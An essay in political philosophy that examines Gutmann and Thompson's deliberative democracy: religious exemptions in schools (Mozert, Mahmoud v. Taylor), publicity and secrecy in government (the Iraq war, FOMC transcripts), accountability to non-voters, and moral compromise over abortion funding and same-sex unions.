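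Galston's principle also becomes harder to carry out the more fairly it is applied. Kennedy worried that families of other religions would ask to miss other lessons, and a parent who accepts Galston's argument has to agree that they may. If a dozen families each have a different list, a school may not be able to cope. That practical burden is a good reason to limit accommodation, and a school board can estimate it or try the arrangement and see. But it does not show that nobody seeking fair terms could accept the parents' claim.

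Gutmann and Thompson's own list of live controversies makes it hard to rule out the request. The French essay includes vouchers for public and private schools among the debates in which deep moral differences surface. A voucher could pay for schooling that is religious in every lesson. If fair-minded people can favour that, they can surely favour letting a child sit out one reading class.

### How much the reply concedes

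In *Democratic Disagreement*, their reply to the critics in that collection, Gutmann and Thompson (1999) answer that Galston's argument is better than any the parents made, and that it carries more weight before a school board than before a court.

The first half of this reply is a large concession. If Galston's argument passes the test, the accommodation was not unreasonable, and the parents went wrong only in how they argued for it. Gutmann and Thompson can say this consistently, since they test the argument for a policy and not the policy itself. But their verdict on *Mozert* then covers only the testimony in that case, and a school board can't use it to decide whether to grant the same accommodation to a family that makes a better argument.

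The parents' own argument may also not have been so much worse. Lively relied on their cross-examination, in which Frost testified that if a lesson described another religion in detail, her children would have to learn that it was in error, which no public school could agree to teach. Boggs thought that skilful questioning had drawn out such answers, and that the answers described what the parents would like in an ideal school, not what they believed the county owed them. He wrote that an exemption or an alternative book was "all they have ever asked for" in their pleadings and arguments. They asked for it under the First Amendment, which protects every religion, so their legal claim already had the general form that Galston gave it, even if Frost never put it that way herself.

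The other half of the reply makes sense as a point about institutions, because a board can try an arrangement for a year and drop it if it fails, while a court that recognises a constitutional right has to respect it in every later case. Boggs similarly distinguished a "rough and ready" local adjustment from a legal duty to justify every refusal. But these parents had already obtained a local adjustment, and the board had taken it away.

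Telling the parents to take their argument to the board helps them only if the board has to answer it. Under Gutmann and Thompson's theory it does, because the board imposes the rule. Gutmann and Thompson should therefore have been more critical of the Hawkins County board. They have not conceded that the parents had a constitutional right, or that the board had to grant their request after a fair hearing. But a board that prefers the children to go elsewhere has not given the parents a reason they could accept.

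American law has since moved towards the parents. In the US Supreme Court case *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), families in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted their young children excused from lessons with storybooks about same-sex marriage and gender identity. The school board had at first allowed this, then stopped, partly because so many parents asked. Six justices held that the families were likely to win, and that until the case ended the board should warn them about such lessons and let their children leave. Justice Alito wrote that the test is whether a lesson substantially interferes with a child's religious development, and that whether it counts as "exposure" is "not the touchstone".

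Alito also rejected the argument that the parents should rely on the democratic process, since hundreds of them had already pleaded with the board and courts exist partly to protect people who lose in that process. This weakens the idea that a school board is the natural place to make Galston's argument. But the Maryland board had given teachers suggested replies, including one telling a child that a remark about gender was "hurtful", and nobody proved anything like that in Tennessee. The justices were also interpreting the Constitution, so their ruling does not settle what reasons citizens morally owe one another.

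### Fish: respect for those who already agree

Stanley Fish, a literary theorist who also writes about law, thinks repairs like Galston's miss the problem. In *Mutual Respect as a Device of Exclusion*, another essay in the 1999 collection, he argues that "mutual respect" extends only to people who already accept the terms on which liberals offer it. On his account, everyone else is unreasonable by definition, so liberals can ignore them while believing they have excluded nobody.

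Frost's testimony shows why this has some force. "We cannot be tolerant," she said, "in that we accept other religious views on an equal basis with ours." Lively replied that the schools wanted only civil tolerance, in which people live and let live, and did not ask anyone to believe that all religions are equally true. But a course that sets many religions and moral outlooks side by side, and invites the child to respond from her own values, already treats religious truth as something for individuals to decide. A mother who objects because she thinks that uncorrected error endangers her daughter's soul has understood the course correctly.

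In their French essay, Gutmann and Thompson explicitly deny that either their procedural or their substantive principles are morally neutral, which answers the charge that they pretend to be neutral. Every theory of legitimate law has to treat some justifications as inadequate, and a theocracy would exclude far more. Fish can hardly deny this, because he thinks all political orders rest on convictions that somebody disputes. His essay therefore doesn't help the school board choose between Frost's convictions and its own.

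Fish's objection to the word "unreasonable" is stronger, because the word makes a moral disagreement sound like a failure of thinking. Someone who puts obedience to God above fair cooperation may reason well from that starting point. Telling her that she is wrong about what she owes her fellow citizens would be more honest than calling her unreasonable.

But Frost was probably not such a person. Boggs observed that the parents did not object to schools teaching civil tolerance, including the idea that all religions have the same political rights. They refused to call other religions equally true, as most devout people would, and they asked nothing of other families, only that the school treat their own children differently. None of this shows that they refused to seek fair terms. The case is therefore a good example for Fish if Gutmann and Thompson count the parents as unreasonable, but not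 if they accept Galston's argument.

### George: natural law and slavery

Robert George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, has almost the opposite complaint. He thinks he is already taking part in the argument that Fish says devout citizens cannot enter on liberal terms, and that he is winning it. George belongs to the natural-law tradition, which holds that people can discover basic moral truths by reason, without help from revelation. His *Law, Democracy, and Moral Disagreement* (1997) reviewed Gutmann and Thompson's book for the *Harvard Law Review*.

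A natural-law argument against abortion can go like this. A human embryo is a living member of the human species. Every member of the species has the same basic right to life, however young or dependent. Therefore the law should protect the embryo. The first premise is biological, and anyone can examine the second without relying on the Bible. Gutmann and Thompson agree that arguments of this kind pass their test. But Gutmann has objected that natural-law theories put the interpretation of fundamental rights beyond democratic challenge.

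George's harder challenge compares abortion to slavery. Many defenders of slavery were educated and apparently sincere, and they denied a whole class of human beings the protection of the law. Hardly anyone now thinks that abolitionists should have treated the slaveholders' position as reasonable. An opponent of abortion believes he is in the abolitionists' situation. When Gutmann and Thompson tell him that both sides of his dispute are reasonable, they seem to ask him to admit that the unborn have a weaker claim than the slaves had, which he denies.

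Gutmann and Thompson can answer with the contrast they draw between abortion and segregation. The enslaved were, beyond any reasonable doubt, people who were owed reasons, whereas the dispute over abortion is largely about whether a fetus has that standing. George can reply that slaveholders also disputed the standing of slaves. But slaveholders relied on false claims about slaves' capacities, and their own conduct contradicted those claims. Southern legislatures made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which they would not have done if they had believed that slaves could not learn.

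This seems enough to justify treating the two cases differently, but the justification doesn't come from reciprocity. A fetus cannot demand reasons as slaves could from their masters, but neither can a newborn, and nobody concludes that we may do what we like to babies. We need a separate account of who counts morally before we can ask which reasons people could accept. George has such an account and is entitled to argue for it, but he still has to show that those who reject it are making a mistake as plain as the slaveholder's. The long philosophical argument over the moral status of early embryos suggests that it is not that plain.

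### Two more permissive rules

Rawls eventually relaxed the rule on religious argument that critics had attacked. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) he allowed citizens to bring religious reasons into political debate at any time, provided that adequate political reasons follow in due course. Philosophers call this condition the *proviso*. Under the proviso, Frost could have opened with scripture at the board meeting, and her claim would have been acceptable if somebody had later made Galston's argument, although the board might still have rejected it.

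Rawls would probably have been more sympathetic to the claim than Gutmann and Thompson were. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wanted schools to teach every child about constitutional rights, including that leaving one's religion is not a crime. He also wanted schools to prepare children to support themselves, but he did not want the state to promote personal independence as an ideal for the whole of life. A follower of Rawls could therefore let the children skip the Holt readers as long as they learned civics properly elsewhere.

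Other philosophers, notably Gerald Gaus, drop the demand for shared reasons. On this *convergence* view, a law is justified if each citizen has sufficient reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ and they cannot understand one another's. A religious reason can then block a rule, though it could never justify imposing one on non-believers. Frost could use the Bible to show that she had no sufficient reason to accept the no-exemption rule, and an exemption would follow almost automatically. She could not use it to remove the books from other people's classrooms.

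This conclusion follows a little too easily, because the child is the one who would miss the lessons. Convergence theorists can say that a parent's reasons count as an eight-year-old's, or that the eight-year-old has her own claim to find out what other people believe. In the second case, they have to weigh that claim against her mother's. Gutmann and Thompson faced the same problem, and so does Galston.

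### A test open to everyone

The reciprocity test is harder for some speakers to meet than for others, even though it applies to everyone and anyone may use an accessible argument. A parent who dislikes the Holt series because the stories are dull can say so at a board meeting in the words she would use at home, but Frost has to find a second argument, about conscience and equal treatment, that leaves out what she cares about most. She needed a political theorist to state that argument for her, which happened only after her children had left school.

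Philosophers disagree about how much harm such demands do. Robert Audi, who defends a principle of restraint in *Religious Commitment and Secular Reason*, thinks religious citizens can observe it without losing what their faith contributes to public life. Paul Weithman is more doubtful, because many people learn to be good citizens in their churches. *Convergence in the Public Square* (2013), which discusses both, treats it as largely an empirical question whether restraint would weaken the churches' role in teaching citizenship, or at least cause believers "significant frustration and alienation". This seems right, so examining the definition of reciprocity can't answer the question.

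The school's rule was just as general, and its costs fell just as unevenly. Boggs calculated that even modest tuition at a religious school came to about as much as an average resident paid in state and local taxes (the passage appears in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's abridged *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*). A rich family with Frost's beliefs could have left the public school without much trouble.

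Gutmann and Thompson can reply that an unequal burden is not necessarily unfair. A law against assault burdens violent people more than others, but they have no grounds for complaint. That reply works when the law stops people from doing something they had no right to do. The dispute was over whether Frost had a right to keep her children away from these books, so the reply cannot settle her case.

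Boggs suggested a better test of the rule, which was to imagine other people choosing the books. He thought the court's decision would allow a school to expel pupils who refused to read the King James Bible as literature. He also thought it would leave Jewish pupils with no free exercise complaint about readers that gave an overwhelmingly negative view of Jews, so long as the books did not teach this as religious truth. Gutmann and Thompson could condemn the anti-Jewish readers, since no Jewish parent could accept them as fair. They would find it harder to condemn a board that assigned the Bible as literature every day for eight years, told pupils that they need not believe any of it, and refused all exemptions. Secular parents in that county would soon ask for an exemption, such as letting their children read an older textbook in the library.

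## Who must hear the reasons, and who must answer for the decision?

Vicki Frost could challenge the Holt readers because she could read them. Other decisions are often harder to challenge because the officials met in private, wrote for specialists or relied on secret evidence. Gutmann and Thompson address these obstacles with their principles of publicity and accountability.

### Two senses of "public"

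In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson say that reasons must be public in two senses. First, people must deliberate in public, "not merely in the privacy of one's mind". Rousseau's democracy lacks this public deliberation, because each citizen works out alone what is right for society and then comes to the assembly to vote. Second, people must give reasons whose content the people they address can understand. This is the accessibility step of the reciprocity test.

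Officials can meet either demand without the other. Anyone may attend a planning inquiry, but attending doesn't help them much if the engineers and lawyers talk only in jargon. A cabinet may argue in plain English but never tell anyone outside what it argued.

The demand for public deliberation doesn't specify how public it must be. The contrast with Rousseau rules out solitary reflection, but not a committee that argues in private. Under the principle of publicity, the committee's members must at least give their reasons in public. Whether they must also let people watch depends partly on how an audience affects the argument.

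Under Kant's less demanding test, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not openly admit the rule behind it without defeating its purpose. Pitseys points out in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* that officials can apply this test without telling anybody their reasons. Gutmann and Thompson want officials to state their reasons to actual people, who may raise objections the officials would never have thought of.

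### Experts and secrets

Gutmann and Thompson set two conditions for relying on experts: an intelligible explanation and independent grounds for trust. Neither requires citizens to have technical knowledge. Suppose a weapons inspector reports that a factory is clean. A citizen who knows no chemistry can follow an account of which buildings the team entered and what they tested for. She can also find out whether the inspector's earlier reports proved accurate and whether rival experts had a chance to criticise this one.

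Secrecy makes both conditions harder to meet. If the file is classified, the analysts can't fully describe the basis of their conclusion. Citizens also can't tell whether other analysts disagreed, so they have to trust that the checks worked.

Officials still sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, and they can justify it publicly without giving away the secret. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), police who announced the date of a raid on the local mafia would find an empty house. But they can say openly that they carry out surprise raids, explain why, and let people object to the practice.

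The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view. He thought that secrecy could make some acts right that would be wrong if done openly, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly secret. Citizens could then hardly object to the practice, because they wouldn't know anyone defended it.

A good reason for hiding evidence does not make the evidence any better, hence Gutmann and Thompson's condition that people can challenge it later.

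### The case for war in Iraq

From October 2002, the Bush administration made the case for war to Congress and later at the United Nations. Officials said that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction or could soon have them, and that he had supported terrorists who might strike the United States again. They also said that he had tyrannised his own people and destabilised the Middle East.

Anyone could understand these reasons, but citizens could not check all of them. Almost nobody disputed that Saddam was a tyrant, and people could argue about whether that justified an invasion without seeing classified intelligence. Citizens could also read what the UN inspectors reported, but the administration based its claims about weapons and terrorists partly on secret intelligence that they could not assess at the time. Critics doubted that the threat was imminent and wanted the government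 to try everything short of war first.

The debate over whether to invade Iraq ended when the invasion began in March 2003. Gutmann and Thompson think that no amount of deliberation would have prevented the war, but that the debate was still worth having. Because the administration had given reasons for invading, critics could later show that those reasons were poor. They would have had much less to refute if the president had said only that he was commander-in-chief.

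The later challenge could damage the administration's reputation for judgment and hurt Bush's chances of re-election, although he won in 2004. It could also increase pressure to involve the United Nations in rebuilding Iraq. If officials had deceived people, it could show that they had been wrong about weapons and had also failed to respect citizens. It could not undo the invasion or bring back anyone killed in it.

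Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge that an earlier challenge would have been better, but their rule on secrecy should probably be stricter. If a government may use secret evidence as long as people can challenge it later, citizens get the least protection when a decision is irreversible, which is when they need it most. The harder a decision is to reverse, the sooner someone outside the executive should examine the evidence. Opposition legislators could do this in a closed session and then say publicly whether the evidence supports the government's claims.

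Even public evidence doesn't always change minds. Pitseys quotes the legal scholar Mark Fenster on the period before the invasion of Iraq, when large parts of the American public believed in a proven link between Saddam and al-Qaeda. They kept believing it long after enough information existed to disprove it. Correcting this mistake didn't require declassifying anything. Publicity allows people to come across evidence and take it seriously, but doesn't ensure that they will.

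### Does an audience improve the argument?

The social theorist Jon Elster argued that an audience has a civilising effect even on hypocrites. A politician who wants a subsidy for his friends can't easily admit that in public, so he talks about fairness. He then has to stay roughly consistent with what he said, and in time he may even come to believe it.

James Madison, by contrast, saw a benefit in the secrecy of the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. If the members had committed themselves publicly at the start, he said, they would have felt obliged to defend their first positions, whereas in private they could give way to a better argument. The political theorist Simone Chambers adds that speakers who want to please a crowd tend to choose shallow or manipulative reasons. Research by the political scientist Daniel Naurin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,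 also provides some evidence against Elster's prediction. Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union already made public-spirited arguments in private, and that going public risked making their arguments more self-interested.

An accident at the US Federal Reserve gave researchers an unusually good chance to compare the two conditions. Staff had taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, since the 1970s, but members believed that the staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, and all future transcripts after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

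Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) made this comparison in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, using software that estimates how much of each speaker's time goes to each topic. After the change, members interacted less, spoke more from scripts and used more figures. Because the economy was changing too, the researchers also compared new members with experienced ones, expecting the newcomers to worry more about their reputations.

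The newcomers cited more numbers and covered more topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance. In the more spontaneous discussion of interest rates, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Yet their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, took up the newcomers' topics more than before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

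The committee's votes also changed. Calomiris (2020) gives counts of dissents by the Fed's governors, who work in Washington, and by the presidents of its regional banks. The figures below show those counts through 1993 and after.

| Members | Dissents, 1957–1993 | Dissents, 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 204 (5.5 a year) | 4 (0.2 a year) |
| Regional bank presidents | 169 (4.6 a year) | 72 (3.6 a year) |

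Calomiris thinks that members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, publishing the transcripts moved some of the argument to where the public can see even less of it. But the governors and the bank presidents both knew that the Fed would publish the transcripts, so publication alone cannot explain why the governors almost stopped dissenting while the presidents continued.

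These results are also hard to apply to a parliament, because central bankers are appointed specialists whose audience will read their remarks five years later. And citing more figures doesn't show that they gave better moral reasons, which Gutmann and Thompson hope publicity will encourage.

Officials can also discuss options in private and justify the result in public. Elster recommended that constitution writers work in closed committees and then debate in an open assembly. The committees could discuss the options seriously, and any deal they made would have to withstand public scrutiny. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017), a doctoral dissertation that Thompson supervised, similarly treats secrecy and openness as complementary. Elster's arrangement fits the principle of publicity well, provided that the assembly can in practice reject or amend the committees' proposals, but in some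 parliaments the open debate is a formality.

Pitseys is more suspicious of secrecy. He was a political adviser during the 2010 and 2011 negotiations to form a Belgian government, which took a record time. He argues that conformity, bargaining and empty rhetoric can occur in private too, and that a reasonable citizen could not accept letting the negotiators judge for themselves whether secrecy improves their work.

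That seems right, and it is a good reason to require a public justification for negotiating in private as well as for the eventual decision. Publishing a record after a delay, as the Fed does, would also help. Without a record, outsiders may hear a good reason for the final deal but never learn which alternatives the negotiators dropped, or why.

### Answering to people who cannot vote

An election gives voters only an occasional chance to judge everything a representative has done. According to Vercellone (2013), in *Representación y responsabilidad en la teoría de democracia deliberativa*, Gutmann and Thompson argue in their 1996 book that representatives should justify their decisions continuously, as they make them. Representatives do not have to do whatever voters want. They may follow popular taste about the look of a public sculpture, but should not give in to a majority when doing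 so would endanger another group's life or liberty.

Representatives also owe reasons to moral constituents who cannot vote. In Gutmann and Thompson's example, an American law allows toxic waste to be exported to neighbouring countries. They argue that the law's supporters cannot justify it by saying that the people there agreed to take the waste if nobody had properly informed those people. People who don't know what the waste contains have not shown that they find the terms fair.

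It is less clear what it would mean for a senator from Ohio to answer to a villager who lives beside the dump. Ferejohn (2006) says that one agent is accountable to another if the first has a duty to the second and the second has some means of enforcing it. The villager can't vote against the senator, so on this definition the senator may have a duty to her without being accountable to her.

Legislators could still publish a description of the waste in her language, hear testimony from her village, and reply to its objections on the record before they vote. They could also let the villagers sue the exporter in American courts. The right to sue would probably help her most, since a senator can hear a foreign villager's testimony and lose nothing by ignoring it. American voters might punish the senator on her behalf, but that depends on how generous they are towards strangers, and limited generosity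 was part of the original problem.

Another possibility is to require consent between governments. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, an exporting country must obtain the importing state's consent before it ships hazardous waste. The importing state can therefore refuse a shipment, but the ministers who consent may live far from where the waste is dumped.

It is unclear how many people count as affected under this principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, notes that Roman private law contained the maxim that what touches all must have the approval of all. Some modern theorists would give a say to everyone a decision affects, others only to those subject to its authority. *Who Should Decide* notes that both rules would extend democracy well beyond national borders. Gutmann and Thompson ask for reasons rather than votes, which makes a very large constituency easier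 to accept, but they still need some limit. When the Fed raises interest rates, borrowers in other countries may pay more. The committee can hardly answer each of them, even though some are harmed more than many Americans.

Vercellone reports that Gutmann and Thompson offer no fixed rule for when officials must look beyond their own voters. They ask only that officials be able to justify a decision to anyone it affects. This requirement helps with the uninformed villagers, but less so if the villagers know the risks and object, while a town in Ohio objects just as strongly to keeping the waste. The senator owes both groups reasons, and the principle of accountability does not specify how much extra weight, if any, she should give the people who elected her.

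Answering to future citizens is harder still, because some of them will live with the waste after everyone who voted on it is dead. Nobody can inform them, and they cannot testify or sue. Gutmann and Thompson would consider their claims as far as people today can understand them through deliberation. This is sensible, but in practice legislators would answer to one another, using guesses about what future people could accept. Those guesses may improve the decision, but nobody can hold the legislators to them unless some living person has the authority to object on behalf of the unborn.

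## What do opponents owe each other when both sides have acceptable reasons?

Legislators can give public reasons to everyone a law affects and still face opponents whose reasons pass the same tests, as happens over abortion. Gutmann and Thompson (1996) call this a *deliberative disagreement*, in which citizens still disagree about basic moral principles "even though they seek a resolution that is mutually justifiable" (quoted in May 2005, *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*). A vote settles the law for now, but the two sides still have to pass next year's budget together. Gutmann and Thompson's *principles of accommodation* concern how opponents should treat each other while the disagreement lasts.

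### Integrity and magnanimity

Pamental (1998), in *What is it Like to be a Deliberative Democrat?*, sets out the 1996 book's two groups of principles. One group, *civic integrity*, requires citizens to take the same position whoever is listening, to act as they speak, and to accept the wider implications of their principles. Imagine a senator who calls abortion murder at a church supper and a private matter at a fundraiser. He fails the first requirement, and if he quietly helps his daughter get an abortion, his conduct contradicts what he said at the church. If he also votes against medical care for poor infants, he has to explain how that vote fits a principle that protects all human life. He could perhaps argue that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to help, but then he has to accept what that argument implies elsewhere.

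Civic integrity requires more than passing the reciprocity test. A cynic can pass it, but his opponents would have little reason to respect him as someone with a moral conviction.

Citizens should show *civic magnanimity* by acknowledging that their opponents' position rests on principles about which people can reasonably disagree, and by staying open to persuasion. They should also practise the *economy of moral disagreement*, which means justifying their own policy in a way that rejects as little as possible of their opponents' reasonable positions.

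In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson ask citizens to go beyond politeness and consider an opposing view on its merits, rather than explain it away as the product of bad motives, poor judgment or upbringing. They make an exception when someone can show that the view does depend on such a defect. A pro-choice campaigner who says that her opponents only want to control women would need evidence about those opponents, as would a pro-life campaigner who says that the other side only cares about convenience.

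Pamental infers from this that citizens need training in logic and in weighing evidence. Levinson (1998), in *Learning to Live Together, or Moral Deliberation 101*, replies that many deep moral commitments do not yield to logical scrutiny, and that the aim is to learn to live with disagreement. Her reading fits the theory better, because Gutmann and Thompson ask people to be open to persuasion but don't predict that many will change their minds about abortion.

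### Changing the reasons or changing the policy

Gutmann and Thompson describe the economy of moral disagreement in two ways, with different consequences. In the first, which Pamental quotes, citizens look for "the rationale which minimizes rejection of the position they oppose". The 2004 chapter similarly calls for justifications that minimise differences. On this reading, a citizen keeps her policy and chooses carefully among the arguments for it.

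But May also quotes passages from the 1996 book in which Gutmann and Thompson write that pro-choice advocates should move "a small but significant way" towards pro-life concerns, and that accommodation may permit or even require moral compromise. Here the citizen gives up part of what she wanted. Gutmann and Thompson try to combine the two ideas by saying that citizens should accommodate their opponents as far as possible "without compromising their own moral convictions", a phrase Levinson quotes. This is possible if a person can vote for a law while still believing that another would be better.

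The two readings can require different things, as the American dispute over same-sex unions shows. In December 1999 the Vermont Supreme Court ruled that the state had to offer same-sex couples the benefits of marriage, and left the legislature to decide how. The following year the legislature created civil unions, which gave these couples the rights of marriage under state law without the name. A supporter of same-sex marriage who economised only on her reasons would have kept asking for marriage. She would have argued from fidelity and mutual care, which her opponents also valued, and would not have called them bigots. If she had also economised on the policy, she would have accepted civil unions.

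Civil unions did not last long as a settlement. Massachusetts began to marry same-sex couples in 2004, Vermont itself switched to marriage in 2009, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage. Public support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to about 70 percent in the early 2020s, according to Gallup's polls, although support among Republicans has since fallen.

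It is hard to say from this history whether the compromise was good. Couples in Vermont could inherit from each other and make medical decisions for each other years earlier than they might have otherwise, and their neighbours had time to get used to the idea. But the couples also had to accept a status that many of them found insulting. Many people who now regard the old marriage laws as plain discrimination would deny that the dispute was ever a deliberative disagreement. If they are right, supporters of same-sex marriage had pragmatic reasons to accept civil unions in 2000 but did not owe their opponents the concession.

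Some forms of economy fall between these readings. In the openDemocracy series, Gutmann and Thompson suggest that a bioethics commission may concentrate on questions where its members can reach some consensus and leave aside those that would polarise them. They cite the Warnock committee in Britain and an American commission on fetal tissue research as bodies that showed this kind of respect. Opponents can also cooperate on a related policy. People who disagreed about invading Iraq could still work together on rebuilding it, though that would be harder if supporters of the war questioned its critics' patriotism or if critics opposed the spending the troops needed.

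### Four ways to pay for abortions

Gutmann and Thompson's most detailed proposal concerns public money. The Hyde Amendment, which took effect in 1977, bars the US government from paying for abortions through Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, except in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The philosopher George Sher defended this kind of rule in 1981 as a moral compromise. Women would keep the legal right to an abortion, and citizens who thought abortion wrong would have to tolerate it but not pay for it through their taxes.

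Gutmann and Thompson reject Sher's compromise. They argue that a state that pays for childbirth but not for abortion puts almost irresistible pressure on a poor woman to continue her pregnancy, and so violates her basic liberty. May also supports public funding, but he thinks this is a poor argument for it, because a government that offered large tax breaks to small families would not violate the liberty of people who wanted more children. Whether withholding the money wrongs a poor woman depends on whether justice entitles her to it, and reasonable people disagree about that too. May credits Alan Wertheimer with noticing that it is odd for Gutmann and Thompson to treat funding as non-negotiable while asking everyone to compromise elsewhere.

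May's own argument for funding is egalitarian. He cites a study of North Carolina, where the state's abortion fund was available only intermittently. When there was no money, 37 percent of the women who would otherwise have had an abortion carried the pregnancy to term. Women who did raise the money often raised it late, when the procedure cost more. In 2001 the average charge at a clinic was $364 at ten weeks and $1,290 at twenty.

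May distinguishes three ways a state that funds abortions could try to spare objectors from paying for them. It could exempt sincere objectors from the part of their taxes that would go to abortions, rely on voluntary donations that supporters make on top of their taxes, or let supporters earmark part of the tax they already owe. Gutmann and Thompson reject the exemption because it would increase other people's tax bills. They seem to favour earmarking, but May points out that they don't clearly distinguish it from donations. Their two models are a box on Colorado's tax form through which people donate part of their refund, and the federal box for the Presidential Campaign Fund, which redirects tax they already owe.

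Suppose a state has 100 taxpayers, of whom 60 support abortion funding and 40 object to it. Abortions for poor women cost $2,000 a year and all other public services cost $98,000. Everyone pays an equal share unless the arrangement requires otherwise.

| Arrangement | Each objector pays | Each supporter pays | Money for abortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxation | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
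| No funding | $980 | $980 | $0 |
| Exemption for objectors | $980 | $1,013.33 | $2,000 |
| Voluntary donations | $980 | $1,013.33, if all give equally | $2,000, if all give equally |
| Earmarked taxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The exemption and the donations produce the same bills, as long as every supporter gives. May objects to both because, if justice requires the service, everyone should help pay for it, just as rich people who sincerely oppose redistribution still have to pay their taxes.

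Earmarking avoids this unfairness but changes very little. Under ordinary taxation, $20 of each objector's money goes to abortions and $980 to everything else. With earmarking, each supporter directs $33.33 to abortions, which leaves $966.67 for roads, schools and so on. The supporters now contribute only $58,000 of the $98,000 that other services cost, and the objectors make up the difference with their full $1,000 each. May calls the arrangement "entirely cosmetic" because objectors pay as much as before and the same number of women get abortions.

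Earmarking would have a real effect if too few supporters filled in the form. If only 30 did, and the form limited each to $33.33, the fund would have $1,000 and might turn away half the women. It would then work like a partial version of the funding ban that Gutmann and Thompson reject.

An objector might still prefer the form, because many people see a moral difference between paying for an act and paying for something else that frees another person's money for it. If the form eases her conscience with almost no burden on anyone, the state has a decent reason to print it. But the form is then a courtesy that does nothing for pro-life citizens who want fewer abortions.

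May also denies that an objector's conscience gives her any claim to relief. In his view, complicity in an act is a moral problem only if the act is wrong, and a state that stays neutral on the ethics of abortion cannot assume that abortion is wrong. He gives her complaint no more weight than a libertarian's complaint about paying for public libraries. May thinks that men who refused to serve in South Africa's apartheid-era army were justified because they were right about the injustice. This reasoning is harsh on pacifists, because a government that believed its war was just would have no reason to excuse them merely for their beliefs. Many democracies excuse pacifists without agreeing with them. But Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge that these governments still make pacifists pay for the army, so the practice gives little support to a tax exemption for opponents of abortion.

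### Correcting a position and compromising it

May uses the funding dispute to attack the wider idea that reasonable disagreement is itself a reason to compromise. He imagines Jane, a politician who supports legal abortion with public funding. If she changes her plan because someone shows her a flaw in it, she has *corrected* her position, since she now thinks the new plan is better. If she still thinks the old plan was better but accepts another because people disagree with her, she has *compromised*.

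A moderate position on abortion need not be a compromise, though people often confuse the two. Somebody may hold it because she thinks it gives life and liberty their proper weight. Rival parties can also strike a bargain that turns out to be fairer than what either proposed. May would say that its fairness is then a reason for both parties to correct their views.

Jane may have *pragmatic* reasons to compromise, for example because she lacks the votes or because the dispute could turn violent. May says that such reasons are sometimes the weightiest moral reasons a politician has. He thinks it was morally acceptable for South Africa's parties to agree on a power-sharing cabinet before the 1994 election. But he condemns the American compromises of 1820 and 1850, which allowed slavery to continue in some territories, even if the abolitionists could not have prevented them.

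May denies that Jane has a *principled* reason to moderate her party's programme, meaning one that would apply even if she had nothing to gain. He therefore imagines that her party has won by a landslide and can pass its whole programme without fear of a backlash. He then considers four arguments that she should moderate it anyway.

Contrary to one argument for compromise, the fact that an issue is complex and Jane might be wrong doesn't give her a reason to meet her opponents halfway. The halfway policy might be wrong too, and its position between two others doesn't make it more likely to be right. Jane should listen carefully for objections and change her mind if she hears a good one, but until then her doubt is, in May's phrase, "normatively inert".

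Another argument for compromise is that it shows respect. May distinguishes the respect everyone is owed as a person from the esteem people earn by being thoughtful and sincere. A law that denied pro-life citizens that basic respect would be unjust, and Jane would have to correct it. But she can show them esteem without passing a worse law, by answering their arguments properly, not insulting them and working with them on other matters.

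May argues similarly about accommodation. He thinks a democratic government should include the minority in its deliberations, and he agrees that something has gone wrong if a majority treats pro-life citizens as an evangelical nuisance. But including people in a decision is different from including part of each person's view in the result. If Jane's party campaigned on its abortion policy and won, diluting the policy would not make it more democratic.

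The argument from reciprocity matters most to Gutmann and Thompson. They hold that everyone bound by the terms of cooperation should be able to accept them, which seems to give Jane a reason to look for a policy that pro-life citizens could accept. May replies that a policy can distribute benefits and burdens fairly even if some reasonable people find it morally unacceptable. He adds that Jane's policy would satisfy Rawls's standard, because she defends it with political values and asks nobody to give up a religious or philosophical outlook. Robert George would dispute this, since he thinks no one can defend a right to abortion without taking a view on the moral status of the fetus.

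May could have replied more simply, because Gutmann and Thompson test reasons and don't require agreement on the conclusion. Once Jane has given pro-life citizens a justification that people seeking fair terms could accept, she has met the requirement of reciprocity. Gutmann and Thompson need a further argument to show that she also owes those citizens concessions in the law.

### Does doubt favour the middle?

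In the most developed reply, *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, Kappel (2018) tries to base that argument on how disagreement affects confidence. He describes two equally thoughtful and well-informed people, Adele and Betty, who disagree about a policy. He accepts that if Adele has weighed everything and found one policy best, she can't coherently think she has most reason to choose another. But learning that someone like Betty disagrees should usually make her less sure of the moral view behind her choice.

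Kappel agrees with May that a loss of confidence does not by itself favour a compromise. If Adele's confidence in her view falls from 90 to 60 percent, she may have even less confidence in any position between her view and Betty's. He therefore adds the *Reduced Weight Principle*, under which someone who becomes less sure of a moral commitment should give less weight to the considerations it identifies. The values that Adele and Betty share, such as respect and inclusion, then carry relatively more weight.

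Adele's confidence in her disputed view could change her decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the view would favour her own policy over the compromise by 10 points if she were certain of it, and that inclusion favours the compromise by 7. If the view's weight falls in proportion to her confidence, her policy wins by 9 points to 7 when she is 90 percent confident, but the compromise wins by 7 to 6 when she is 60 percent confident.

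The reply works only if inclusion counts in favour of the compromise. May denies this because he thinks Jane can include and respect her opponents without changing the law. If he is right, the 7 becomes a zero and Adele's doubts make no difference.

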